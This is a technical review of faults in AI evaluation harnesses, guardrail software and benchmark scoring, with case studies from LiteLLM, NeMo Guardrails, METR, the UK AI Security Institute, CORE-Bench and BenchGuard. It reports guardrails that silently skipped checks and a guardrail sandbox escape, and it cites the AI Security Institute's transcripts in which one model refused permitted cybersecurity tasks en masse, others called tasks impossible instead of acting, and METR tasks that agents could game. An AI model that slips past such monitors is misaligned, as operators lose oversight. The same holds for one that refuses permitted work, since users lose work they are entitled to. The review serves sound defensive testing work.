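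Zhao and colleagues don't explain how anyone noticed the BBQ fault, and it is unclear whether it has been fixed. In *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues list no BBQ fix in the notes for version 0.4.10, and the notes for version 0.4.12 don't list one either. The developers could have fixed it in a release between those versions or described the fix in more general terms.

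### Testing the code that computes scores

Users found the IoU and LongBench faults by comparing the harness's scores with something outside it. Zhao and colleagues argue that without an independent reference, a harness's output becomes the standard of correctness. Ordinary unit tests may not help, since a metric can return the same wrong value every time. Zhao and colleagues recommend that developers treat metrics as software under test and check them with metamorphic and differential testing.

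Zhao and colleagues suggest adding metamorphic tests with every new metric, such as a test that a perfect answer does not lower a similarity score. That test is sensible but weak. A metric that computes recall instead of IoU passes it, because a perfect prediction has a recall of 1. A metric that gives almost every summary a score near 1 could pass it too.

Other relations would expose these faults. Swapping the predicted and true regions must leave IoU unchanged, but in the 100-pixel example it changes recall from 0.75 to 0.5. Marking ten more background pixels as the object must lower IoU but does not change recall. The test has to require a strict decrease, because recall would pass a test that only forbids an increase. For LongBench, a tester could pair each summary with the reference for a different document and check that the average score falls sharply. For BBQ, reordering the possible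 answers and updating the answer key to match must not change any grade.

Differential testing automates the comparison that the user of the IoU metric made by hand. Zhao and colleagues recommend comparing the outputs of independent implementations of a metric before each release. But the implementations have to be truly independent. Hugging Face's code cites the OpenMMLab segmentation toolbox as its reference, so comparing the two might miss any mistake carried over from the toolbox.

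Comparing whole harnesses is harder, because two harnesses can produce different scores without either having a bug. Users of LM Eval and another harness, OpenCompass, got different scores for the same model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the harnesses' prompts and scoring rules. A more informative test would run both scorers on the same saved model responses. Any remaining difference would come from the scoring, and developers could then check whether it follows from the documented rules.

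Zhao and colleagues also recommend checking the meaning of data passed between components, not only its format. For example, a scorer might expect a probability for every possible answer but receive only the model's top choice, encoded as numbers of the right type. A format check would accept this, but a check that the probabilities sum to 1 and are not all 0 or 1 could flag it. Such checks can run during every evaluation, so they could catch problems that appear only with a particular model or dataset. They could also address some configuration faults, such as one in which the translation metric COMET accepts a setting and then applies a different one.

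Zhao and colleagues did not try any of these recommendations. They ran no metamorphic or differential tests on the 57 harnesses, so their study can't establish how many scoring faults such tests would catch or how many false alarms they would raise. They did find that scoring faults occur, and that outside comparisons have revealed some of them.

LM Eval's release notes offer some indirect support. Sutawika and colleagues list a fix in version 0.4.12 for a function that should have returned the median score but returned an arbitrary one. Code that takes the middle entry of an unsorted list would behave this way. Given scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, it would return 0.9 instead of 0.4, and a test that reordered the scores would expose the fault. The notes collected by Ecosyste.ms include an earlier fix for exact-match scores that were too low when the harness processed more than one question at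 a time. Running the same questions with two batch sizes would reveal that fault. Both tests are easy to think of once the bugs are known, but developers would have to choose them beforehand.

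## Faults and security advisories in guardrail software

Most public evidence about guardrail faults comes from individual cases. Developers explain faults in pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), users describe them in issues, and security databases publish advisories. A good case report shows how a check failed, and therefore which test would have exposed the fault.

### Guardrails that never ran

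An operator of the LiteLLM gateway can attach a guardrail to a particular model, and would expect it to check every response from that model. Before a fix in March 2026, such a guardrail ran only on streamed responses, which arrive in pieces as the model produces them. michelligabriele (2026), in *fix(proxy): model-level guardrails not executing for non-streaming post_call*, explains that the gateway looks for a guardrail's name in the request's metadata to decide whether to run it. The code copied the names of the model's guardrails into the metadata for streamed responses but not for ordinary ones, so the gateway skipped the check on ordinary responses. The guardrail still ran if a request named it explicitly, so an operator who tested it that way would have noticed nothing wrong.

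A LiteLLM user reported in issue 18363 that guardrails attached to models had no effect. The first fix, pull request 18895, covered only the checks that run before the model call. Pull request 23774, by michelligabriele, used five lines of code to add the missing step for responses, and LiteLLM merged it on 18 March 2026.

The pull request also added ten tests. Eight test the copying function, which already worked, so they would have passed before the fix. The other two check that the model's guardrail runs on an ordinary response and that an unrelated guardrail does not. Only the first of these two should fail if someone deletes the new lines, and mutation testing would reveal this reliance on a single test. A metamorphic test that compares the verdicts on streamed and ordinary responses could have found the original fault without knowledge of the metadata.

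LiteLLM's notes for version 1.89.3 list a later fix that makes the check before the model call run only once for guardrails attached to models, which implies that it had been running more than once.

Another fault arose between OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, and LiteLLM, through which the SDK can send its model calls. In August 2025 a user, lucas-trueffles, reported in issue 1324 of the SDK's project, *LiteLLM: extra_body with guardrails is not taken into account*, that the SDK did not pass on a guardrail's name. The user had put the name in a setting for extra request fields and expected LiteLLM to run the guardrail. The request in LiteLLM's log lacked the name, and the guardrail did not run. The issue lists no fix.

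The user also found that the guardrail ran when a request went straight to LiteLLM, and that other extra fields passed through the SDK intact. Some component must have treated the name `guardrails` differently. A property-based test of the rule "every extra field arrives" would probably miss this fault if it generated field names from random letters. Its generator would have to include names that already have a meaning in LiteLLM.

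Sometimes it is unclear whether a skipped guardrail is a bug. A user wrote in LiteLLM's discussion forum that a guardrail registered through the Python library, rather than the gateway, never ran. The library created the guardrail at start-up but did not call it. The only reply explains that developers who use the library have to call guardrails themselves. By that account, running guardrails automatically is a feature the library lacks, not one that failed, but the user got no warning.

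A guardrail in the website software Drupal is meant to search text for patterns such as credit card numbers. According to *Issue #3580690 by ajv009*, its function for model outputs approved every text without running the search. Drupal's issue page attributes the discovery of the fault to a ready-made configuration for protecting personal data. ajv009 added the search and tests for it. The repaired function still approves streamed responses unchecked, because their full text is not yet available when it runs.

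### Checks that received the wrong data

Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts AI models, offers guardrails with separate rules for inputs and outputs. An operator might, for example, hide people's names only in a model's responses. LiteLLM labelled everything it sent to Bedrock as input, including responses, so Bedrock did not apply the output rules to them. In April 2026, shivamrawat1 proposed a correction in pull request 26144, *fix(bedrock_guardrails): use Bedrock OUTPUT source for apply_guardrail when scanning model responses*.

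This fault is hard to notice because the scan runs and Bedrock applies the input rules correctly. Replacing Bedrock with a stand-in that always returns "block" would not expose it, because LiteLLM would deliver that verdict correctly. To catch the fault, the stand-in would have to check the label on each request, or apply different rules to inputs and outputs as Bedrock does.

LiteLLM's documented behaviour includes a related gap. Bedrock can check whether an answer agrees with a reference text, but according to LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails*, the gateway sends only the answer by default, so this check never blocks anything. Operators can turn on a setting that also sends the system prompt as the reference and the user's latest message as the question. A test based on the documentation would pass with the default setting, even though an operator who had set up the check in Bedrock would expect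 it to work.

Another LiteLLM fault affected its content filter, which searches for patterns and blocked words that an operator has chosen. When an operator switched the filter from masking matches to blocking them, saving the edit erased the custom patterns. Prasad explains in *Fixing a Frustrating Bug in LiteLLM Guardrails* that the interface sent the patterns and blocked words only if they had changed, and that saving without them deleted them. The account is undated, but the fault is probably no older than version 1.79.3, since LiteLLM's notes for that version introduce editing of the filter's settings in the interface.

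Prasad's fix makes the interface send both lists every time. If the server still treats a missing list as empty, a script that sends a partial update could erase the patterns. A property-based test could check, for both the interface and scripts, that changing one setting leaves all the others unchanged. It would generate a configuration, change one setting, save, reload and compare.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library, which checks streamed responses in chunks, had a similar fault. Eight of its checks received the first chunk again each time a new chunk arrived, so they could miss forbidden text later in the response. The code had replaced a placeholder in the shared settings with the first chunk's text, which left no placeholder for the next chunk. Pull request 2006, from June 2026, fills the placeholder in a copy of the settings and adds three tests. A test could not have found this fault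 if it used a single chunk or put the forbidden text in the first chunk.

### Verdicts that had no effect

Guardrail software can also detect a violation but fail to act on it. NeMo Guardrails includes a check that searches text for forbidden patterns. When the check found one in a model's output, it returned a record of the match, but the library let the output through.

NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.actions.output_mapping* documents the library's fallback rule for checks that do not specify how to interpret their results. The library blocks the output if the result is "false" or a number below 0.5, and allows it otherwise. This check returned a record, which is neither true/false nor a number, so the library allowed the output. Returning "true" for a match would also have failed, because the rule treats "true" as permission. The guardrail would have allowed every match and blocked everything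 else, and someone would have noticed quickly. NVIDIA's documentation of the repaired check includes a function that turns a match into a block.

Liao (2026), in *Monitor-Validity Failures*, reproduced this fault and 17 others from 11 projects, using a method called a canary contract. The tester takes the software versions from just before and after a fix and places a harmless marker, such as the name of a forbidden tool, only in the part of the request or response that the fix concerns. If the marker also appeared elsewhere, the faulty version might catch it there and pass the test. The test records whether the guardrail detects the marker and whether the right action follows. In the NeMo case, both versions detected the marker but only the repaired one blocked it.

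Liao sorted the 18 faults by the first step that failed:

| Type | What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | The relevant data was somewhere the guardrail did not look | 5 |
| Adapter | A positive result never led to an action | 5 |
| Authority | Two sources described the same event, and the guardrail relied on the wrong one | 4 |
| Surface | The guardrail did not inspect a new kind of input or stream | 4 |

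In 14 cases, the fault affected enforcement, such as blocking text or stopping a tool call. For five cases, Liao also ran ordinary functional tests, which all passed on the faulty versions. These results show that canary contracts can detect such faults, but not that they would have found them before they were known. Developers had already fixed all 18 faults, so Liao knew where to place each marker. Someone looking for unknown faults would have to try every field, format and route through the software.

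A first fix may again cover only one code path. When NeMo Guardrails ran several checks in parallel and one found a violation, it failed to set the flag that marks a request as stopped. GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails*, a copy of the project's release notes, lists two fixes in version 0.18.0, from 6 November 2025. Pull request 1467 sets the flag for violations in parallel checks, and pull request 1487 does the same for checks that signal a violation by raising an exception. The first fix came with four tests, which cover input checks, output checks and several checks at once.

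### Tests that accepted the wrong behaviour

In June 2026 the developers of NeMo Guardrails were adding tests that replay saved responses from outside models. Such tests are fast and repeatable, but they return the saved response whatever the software sends. Pouyanpi (2026), in *test(recorded): add rails library coverage (5/5)*, proposed several such tests, and Greptile, an automated code reviewer, examined the saved files. For an ordinary response, the prompt to the safety model contained the user's message as the single word "hello", but for a streamed response it contained the message as a raw data structure, and the test still passed. Pouyanpi confirmed the bug and fixed it in the same pull request, number 1978. The malformed prompt may or may not have changed any verdicts.

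The same pull request contained a test with the wrong expected result. The test was meant to check that a fact-checking guardrail blocks an unsupported answer, but it supplied the reference material in the wrong format, which caused a crash after the fact-checking model had responded. The library caught the error and returned its general refusal for internal errors, which the test treated as the correct refusal. Fixing the crash would have made the test fail. Pouyanpi corrected the test's input so that the test expects the real fact-checking refusal, and left the crash for a separate fix.

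Fiddler warns that LiteLLM versions before 1.87.0 answer a blocked request with a server error code instead of the code for a rejected request. LiteLLM fixed the same fault for another company's guardrail, AIM, in version 1.89.3. An application that automatically retries after server errors might keep sending a request that the guardrail has already blocked. Tests therefore need to check why a request failed as well as whether it failed.

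### Guardrails as a security risk

Guardrails process private messages and sometimes passwords or access keys, and they often run with broad permissions. They can therefore do damage even when their verdicts are correct.

LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026), dated 18 March, describes a leak through the gateway's logs. LiteLLM keeps a request's headers, which may contain access keys, for use during the call. If a custom guardrail returned the whole request instead of a short result, LiteLLM logged all of it, including any keys in the headers. Anyone with access to the spending logs or to the records sent to monitoring services could then read the keys. Version 1.82.3 fixes the fault. LiteLLM advised affected operators to review their stored logs and replace any keys that might have leaked. It listed the problem's duration as unknown.

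The leak did not block calls or change responses, so a test that checked only responses would have missed it. A property-based test could put a fake key in the headers, make the guardrail return many kinds of result, and search every log for the key. Its oracle would be simple because the key should never appear in a log.

Guardrails AI is a Python library that runs checks called validators on a model's output. It has had at least two code-injection flaws, in which software runs code from an untrusted source. *PYSEC-2026-1432* (2026), an entry in OSV's database of open-source software flaws, describes one in which a malicious XML file could run code on a user's machine when the library validated it. The flaw affects versions from 0.2.9 until the fix in 0.5.10.

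The second flaw is in how validators are installed. *CVE-2026-31233 Detail* (2026), published on 12 May 2026 in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), reports that the installer did not properly check what a validator package supplied, so a malicious package could run code on the machine of anyone who installed it. The entry covers versions up to 0.6.7.

A security advisory can appear long after the flaw it describes was fixed. OSV published its entry on the XML flaw in Guardrails AI in July 2026, but the fix came in version 0.5.10, and the software had already reached version 0.10 by May.

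Two advisories concern a LiteLLM feature that lets administrators write their own guardrails in Python. LiteLLM has one route for testing this code and another for saving it for production use. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3478* (2026), the production route lacked the test route's safety checks until version 1.82.0. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2601* (2026) describes a flaw in the test route that let code escape its sandbox. An attacker would normally need an administrator's credentials. The entry's text gives the fixed version as 1.83.11, but its list of affected versions ends at 1.83.9.

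Differential testing suits the first of these flaws because a tester could submit the same harmless but forbidden code to both routes and expect both to reject it. The method would miss the sandbox escape if both routes used the same weak sandbox, since their results would agree. Finding that flaw required knowledge of how sandboxes fail, and the entry links to an advisory from the security firm X41 D-Sec.

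Snyk's *nemoguardrails vulnerabilities* lists a directory traversal flaw in versions of NeMo Guardrails before 0.9.1. This kind of flaw can give access to files outside the intended folder. Red Hat (2026) recorded a denial-of-service flaw in the pattern detector of the guardrails-detectors library. If an attacker can stall a guardrail, unchecked content gets through when the application fails open, and legitimate requests are blocked when it fails closed.

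### The malicious Guardrails AI release

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of Guardrails AI, numbered 0.10.1, on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The next day, NVD published the entry on the validator installation flaw, a separate problem in the developers' own code that affected versions up to 0.6.7.

According to NVD, security researchers identified the malicious package within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project. Guardrails AI found no evidence that data had leaked through its own systems. It advised users to move to version 0.10.0 or 0.10.2. It also advised anyone who had installed the malicious version to replace their credentials and check their GitHub accounts.

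Mutation testing and property-based testing do not address this kind of attack, because they test whether the developers' code behaves correctly, not whether someone else has published a package under the same name. Users need other protections, such as checking where a package came from and installing only versions they have approved.

### Why case reports give no failure rate

Users reported the LiteLLM guardrails that did not run and the setting that the Agents SDK did not pass on. Security researchers found the malicious release. The streaming fault in NeMo Guardrails came closest to being discovered by tests. A new test passed, but Greptile noticed the problem in the test's saved files.

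Tests may catch more guardrail faults than this pattern suggests. When a test fails during development, the developer usually fixes the fault before anyone else sees it, so no issue or advisory appears. The same selection effect applies to *The Foundation Cracks* (2025), a study of bugs in language-model libraries. It found that most of the bugs escaped detection because of inadequate test cases, oracles or drivers (the code that sets up and runs a test). This finding helps explain why those bugs got through, but does not show how many others the tests caught.

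Case reports cannot establish a failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. They record only some of the failures, because many silent ones go unnoticed, and they do not count the opportunities. The March 2026 fix to LiteLLM, for example, shows that some responses could go unchecked. Estimating how many did would require knowing how many operators attached guardrails to models, what share of their responses were not streamed, and what share of those a guardrail would have blocked.

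Comparisons between projects are unreliable for similar reasons. LiteLLM accounts for four of Liao's 18 cases, more than any other project, and for many of the faults described here. It may have more faults than its competitors, but the count may also be high because LiteLLM is developed in public and supports many companies' guardrails.

Liao states that the 18 cases do not measure prevalence, because most came from searches for likely faults and all had to be reproducible. A random sample of 55 merged pull requests contained no such repairs, which is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true share of about 5%. Liao later used search terms to pick out 27 candidates from 300 recent pull requests, of which one was confirmed and three were still under examination. The share would be between 0.3% and 1.3% if the search terms missed nothing.

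Even an exact share would measure how often developers repair these faults, not how often guardrails fail, so a project that never noticed its faults would have a share of zero. An operator could measure the failure rate of one installation by regularly sending harmless marked requests along every route and counting how many the guardrail misses.

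## Errors that evaluators found in their own measurements

Organisations that evaluate AI systems have also reported errors in their own results. Their accounts often include an estimate of how much a fault changed a score, which bug reports lack.

### METR's tasks and harnesses

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own, summarises each model by its time horizon. This is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1* reported that METR had revised the tasks behind this figure, adding 73 to the original 170, removing 15 and updating 53. Thirteen of the updates changed only the estimate of how long a human would take. METR redefined the other 40 tasks, which with the 15 removals makes 55, about a third of the original set. It generally removed or redefined a task because the description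 was confusing, agents could easily game the task, or the scoring function had errors, but it does not say how many tasks had each problem.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes one of these scoring faults. Several of METR's tasks told agents to reach a stated score, but the grading code required them to exceed it. This penalised models that followed the instruction, while models that ignored the target got better results. A boundary test using a solution that scores exactly the stated target would have caught the fault.

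After the revision, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR repaired old tasks and added new ones at the same time, so these changes can't be attributed to the faulty tasks alone.

METR also switched harnesses, from Vivaria, which it had built itself, to Inspect. To see whether the switch mattered, it compared results for five models on the original tasks under both:

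| Model | Time horizon under Vivaria (minutes) | Time horizon under Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

METR's comparison of the two harnesses was a form of differential testing, since both received the same tasks and should have produced the same scores. METR compared each model's success rates task by task with a paired t-test, which is more sensitive than comparing two averages because it cancels out differences in difficulty between tasks. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest gap in time horizon, measured in minutes, but its success rates did not differ significantly. A few long tasks can change a time horizon a lot even when average success rates barely differ.

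METR also tested each task separately and found a significant difference on only three. If 170 such tests each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about eight would be significant by luck, so this result gives no reason to suspect particular tasks.

As with LM Eval and OpenCompass, these differences do not show that either harness has a bug. METR suggests that GPT-4o and o3 were sensitive to the scaffold (the prompts and control code that turn a model into an agent) and that Vivaria's happened to suit them better. The gap for o3 disappeared on the revised tasks, with 116 minutes under Vivaria and 119 under Inspect.

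Agreement between the two harnesses does not rule out a scoring error. If a task's scoring function wrongly requires more than the stated target, it will fail the same solution under both.

### A penalty that flattened METR's curves

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the calculation that turns success rates into time horizons. As METR (2026) explains, it models a model's chance of success on a task as

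p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. METR meant to choose the h and β that maximise the weighted log-likelihood, a measure of how well the curve fits the results:

L = Σ w[S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

S is the model's observed success rate on a task, and w is the task's weight, which is lower for tasks that have many close relatives in the suite. But the code maximised a different quantity:

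C × L − β², with C = 10

The added penalty, a form of regularisation, was larger for steeper curves, so the fit had a smaller β and a flatter curve. A strong model succeeds on most of the tasks, so the data mainly fix the upper part of its curve, and flattening the curve lengthens the time horizon, the task length at which it reaches 50%. For example, if a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, a curve through that point reaches 50% at 8 hours with β = 1 and at 9.3 hours with β = 0.9. For a weak model, the data mainly fix the lower part of the curve, so flattening it shortens the time horizon.

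Correcting the mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Earlier models' time horizons changed less, although their 80% time horizons (the task lengths at which they succeed 80% of the time) changed more. METR left the penalty in the code but raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty's effect negligible.

A 20% error is small compared with METR's confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. Those intervals could not have revealed the error, because METR calculates them by resampling tasks and attempts and refitting the same kind of curve.

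METR does not explain how it found the mistake, but two simple tests would have revealed it. A tester could calculate success rates from a curve with known h and β and check that the code recovers both values. A metamorphic test could double every task's weight, which doubles L without changing which curve maximises it. Because this changes the balance between L and the penalty, the faulty code would return a different time horizon.

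METR ran an experiment that amounts to a metamorphic test of the formula it uses to estimate time horizons. It changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Better results should not lower a score, but the estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The code was working as designed. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there flatten the fitted curve, which lengthens a strong model's estimated time horizon. A broken short task that no model can pass could therefore make the strongest models look more capable. METR saw a substantial effect only for Opus 4.6, whose time horizon was closest to the length of the longest tasks.

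Broken tasks would matter even more at higher reliability levels. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) points out that if broken tasks kept every model's success rate at or below 98%, every model's estimated 99% time horizon would be zero.

### Refusals hidden in transcripts

An agent's transcript records its messages, its tool calls and their results. In *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts*, the UK AI Security Institute describes a review of 6,390 transcripts from nine anonymised models. Each model had made ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity tasks, in which it had to find and submit a hidden piece of text called a flag.

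The researchers first read a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks. They then used software to measure the length of every transcript and count its messages and tool calls. Finally, they searched for typical refusal phrases and had a language model label individual messages in a subset of transcripts.

Evaluators found the most serious problem through transcript length. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, B4, ran to around 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in them were refusals. B4 typically entered these refusals into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Since the evaluation counted the refused attempts as failures, B4's score reflected its willingness to do the tasks as well as its skill. For another model, B5, 10% of transcripts contained a standard refusal and 31% contained a warning about the developer's usage policy.

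Every model could call every tool, and errors in reading the calls were negligible. However, models B1, B2 and B3 called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, while an agent following the scaffold's instructions would do so in nearly all of them. On tasks that no model solved, 20–60% of these three models' messages declared the task impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do.

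Two models also produced very little reasoning even though the researchers had set reasoning to "high". The review does not establish why. The setting may have failed to take effect without any error, or the models may have reasoned only briefly.

The institute did not rerun the tasks after fixing these problems, so nobody knows how many more of them B4 could have solved. The language model's labels are less certain than the counts, because the researchers only spot-checked them. Labelling 90 failed transcripts for one type of statement cost about £30, so labelling all 6,390 would cost about £2,100 per type.

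### Correct answers that CORE-Bench rejected

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. According to Anthropic, its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, then 95% with a new scaffold and a repaired benchmark. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the benchmark's developers, reports that the new scaffold raised the score to 78% and the repairs added the remaining 17 percentage points.

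One fault came from the way the developers had set the range of acceptable answers. They ran each task three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, which is meant to contain the result of a further run. For three runs with mean m and standard deviation s, the standard formula is

m ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3)

If all three runs give the same number, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. The grader then rejects correct answers that have been harmlessly rounded. In Anthropic's example, it marked 96.12 as wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991…. A property-based test could have found this fault by rounding correct answers slightly and checking that the grader still accepted them.

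Other tasks had ambiguous instructions, and the grader rejected some valid interpretations. After checking Opus 4.5's answers by hand, the developers accepted eight that the grader had marked as wrong. They also removed a task whose dataset was no longer online.

When the developers built CORE-Bench, the best agents solved only about 20% of its tasks, so a few wrongly rejected answers were hard to spot among the many real failures. Now that agents solve nearly all the tasks, the developers recommend checking the remaining failures by hand. But reviewing failures alone can only raise a score, because it misses answers that the grader wrongly accepted. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a check of successes, in which software and people flag runs that may have passed by exploiting a loophole, and several reviewers decide whether to rescore them.

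### Automated audits with BenchGuard

Checking tasks by hand is slow, and reviewers can miss contradictions between a task's separate files. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, a tool that uses language models to look for these contradictions. It gives a model the task's instruction, reference solution, evaluation script and software environment in a single prompt. The model works out what the task requires, checks each part against the others, and merges any findings that a single fix would resolve. It then reports each finding with evidence from the files, a severity level and a confidence score, and a human expert decides whether the defect is real.

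BenchGuard sorts defects into four classes with 14 types:

| Class | Types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 3 | Uses the wrong method or the wrong data |
| Evaluation script | 5 | Rejects valid answers or checks something the instruction did not request |
| Instruction | 3 | Leaves out essential details or asks for something impossible |
| Environment | 3 | Lacks a required package or contains a wrong file path |

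BenchGuard found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's authors later confirmed. Nine subject experts had already helped review the benchmark, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks. Seven of the defects were in instructions, four in reference solutions and one in an evaluation script. The instruction for that script's task required drugs in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures, but the script searched for the drugs' names, so an agent that followed the instruction would fail.

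Recall is the share of real defects that a tool finds. Five language models each found between seven and ten of 12 known defects, and together they found 11. These figures overstate recall because the list of 12 came from BenchGuard's own audits, so it leaves out any defect the tool never found.

BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, provides a fairer test. Experts had independently revised 17 of 50 tasks, and Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 issues. The best model identified 13 of these (54%), and the five models together identified 20 (83%). However, 21 of the 24 issues were incomplete instructions, and the other three were errors in reference solutions. The experts revised no evaluation scripts, so the 83% does not measure how well BenchGuard finds faults in scoring code.

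Precision, the share of reported defects that are real, is harder to establish because the experts may have missed some defects. On the 17 revised tasks, 56–83% of findings, depending on the model, at least partly matched an expert's issue. Across all 50 tasks, the five models reported 383 findings, many of them overlapping, and 111 matched. Tu and colleagues judged another 24 to be strong candidates for real defects, which brings the total to about 35%. Most of the rest were generic complaints about scoring, objections to defensible scientific choices, or requests for details that the agent already had. The researchers sorted through all the unmatched findings in under an hour.

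The 24 strong candidates come from five tasks. In one, the evaluation code deletes a minus sign from answers, and in another, the limits of an accepted range are reversed. Property-based tests could catch both by requiring that a non-zero answer with the wrong sign fails and that the reference answer passes.

The ScienceAgentBench team has since released a corrected version of the benchmark. Scores changed by −1.9 to +2.0 percentage points for the models and settings that Tu and colleagues list.

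### Harness faults that looked like agent failures

*Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda et al., 2026) describes a testbed that companies could use to choose a language model for a particular job. One of its applications is an agent that translates database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. When the researchers checked the translations against a real Oracle database, they found that many of the agent's apparent failures were faults in the testbed.

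A single network outage caused the testbed to mark 109 pieces of code as failed translations. The testbed also uninstalled any piece of code that raised an error on a test input, even if the original Oracle code was meant to raise the same error. Other code that depended on the uninstalled code then could not run, which explained about 32 of the 41 pieces that the testbed had marked as blocked.

Other faults made scores too high. An empty migration, which translates nothing, beat the agent on every main metric the researchers had published up to that point. One metric compared what the original and translated code printed, and it gave two empty outputs a perfect similarity of 1.0. The original printed nothing in 11 of the first 20 cases, so an agent could score 1.0 on those by doing nothing. Another metric counted a translation as successful if PostgreSQL accepted it. But PostgreSQL accepts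 a function without checking whether the tables and other functions it mentions exist, and about 78% of the successes on this metric were no evidence that the translation worked.

Grynets and colleagues now require every main metric f to satisfy

f(a₀) + ε ≤ f(a)

where a₀ is an agent that does nothing, a is a reference agent, and ε is a positive margin. This is similar to mutation testing, with the agent as the program and the metric as its test. The do-nothing agent is an extreme mutant, and a metric that scores it at least as high as the real agent has failed to kill it. The check is cheap, but passing it is weak evidence, since a metric could penalise empty answers and still reward plausible wrong ones.

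When a result is surprising, the researchers first rule out an outage, then a testbed fault that occurs without the model, then a metric that rewards doing nothing, and then random variation, before they look for a fault in the agent. They justify this order by arguing that a measurement fault can look like any fault in the agent, but never the reverse.

The testbed now records outages as inconclusive instead of as failures. This could excuse an agent whose code exhausts the test database's memory, because the crash could look like a testbed fault. Rerunning the same code helps to tell the two apart, because a crash caused by the agent's code should happen again.

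### Review rules at Inspect Evals

Inspect Evals is a library of more than 200 evaluation tasks for the Inspect harness. Its *Technical Contribution Guide* requires contributors to unit-test any non-trivial change and to run the evaluation from start to finish on a few samples. They should also analyse the transcripts where relevant. A person must review and test any AI-written code before submitting it. A language model reviews each change before a human reviewer does.

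According to the guide, an evaluation should also have published results for at least one leading model, so that reviewers can check whether the Inspect version produces similar scores. This comparison is another form of differential testing, though reviewers could still mistake a small scoring fault for random variation.

Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* gives each task a version such as 1-C so that users don't compare scores from before and after a correction. The number goes up when a change could make results incomparable with earlier ones, and the letter advances when a change affects how users run the task. A repair to the scoring code might move a task from 1-C to 2-C. The system depends on contributors recognising that a change could affect scores.

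The guide does not ask for mutation testing, so reviewers have to notice weak unit tests themselves.

These rules now apply to a smaller share of new work. Inspect Evals no longer accepts code for new evaluations, so developers keep the code in their own repositories and list it in a register. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* describes the quality checks on these listings as "fairly minimal", and the listings do not have to meet Inspect Evals' guidelines on validity, scoring and versioning. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on 23 November, allows only pre-approved contributors to change the library's own code. A listing in the register is therefore much weaker evidence that someone has checked an evaluation's scoring code than a place in the original library.

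## Faults that depend on configuration

A harness or guardrail can work correctly with its default settings and fail with others. Configuration errors make up only 7% of the issues Zhao and colleagues classified, but other kinds of faults may also appear only under particular settings.

Testers usually can't try every configuration, because n on/off settings give 2ⁿ of them. An example from NIST, the US government's standards institute, has 34 switches and therefore about 17 billion configurations. At one test per second, testing them all would take more than 500 years. Changing one switch at a time from the defaults takes only 35 tests, but it misses every fault that requires two non-default settings at once.

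### Covering arrays

T-way testing covers every combination of values for any t settings without trying every configuration. The list of tests is called a covering array. It can be short because each test gives every setting a value and so covers many combinations at once. For example, a gateway with four two-valued settings has 16 configurations, but these five tests cover every pair of values:

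| Test | Guardrail chosen by | Text checked | Response | Action on a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request | Response | Ordinary | Block |
| 2 | Request | Prompt | Streamed | Mask |
| 3 | Model settings | Response | Streamed | Mask |
| 4 | Model settings | Prompt | Ordinary | Mask |
| 5 | Model settings | Prompt | Streamed | Block |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs of values, but these tests would miss the LiteLLM fault in which guardrails attached to a model skipped ordinary responses, because no row combines model settings, a check on the response and an ordinary response. Three-way testing would include that combination and, according to NIST, takes eight tests for four two-valued settings.

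The savings are much larger for NIST's 34 switches. There are 5,984 ways to choose three switches and eight ways to set each trio, which makes 47,872 combinations. Each test covers 5,984 of them, and 33 tests are enough to cover them all:

| Settings combined (t) | Tests for 34 switches |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 33 |
| 4 | 85 |
| 5 | at most 522 |
| 6 | 522 |
| All 34 | 17,179,869,184 |

NIST published the figures for three and six switches, and Kuhn's slides, *Combinatorial Testing*, give the figure for four. The limit for five follows from the figure for six, since tests that cover every combination of six switches also cover every combination of five. The figure for pairs comes from a formula in Dwyer and Stevens's *Covering arrays* (2022). N tests can cover every pair for up to C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉) switches, so seven tests are enough for 15 switches and eight for 35.

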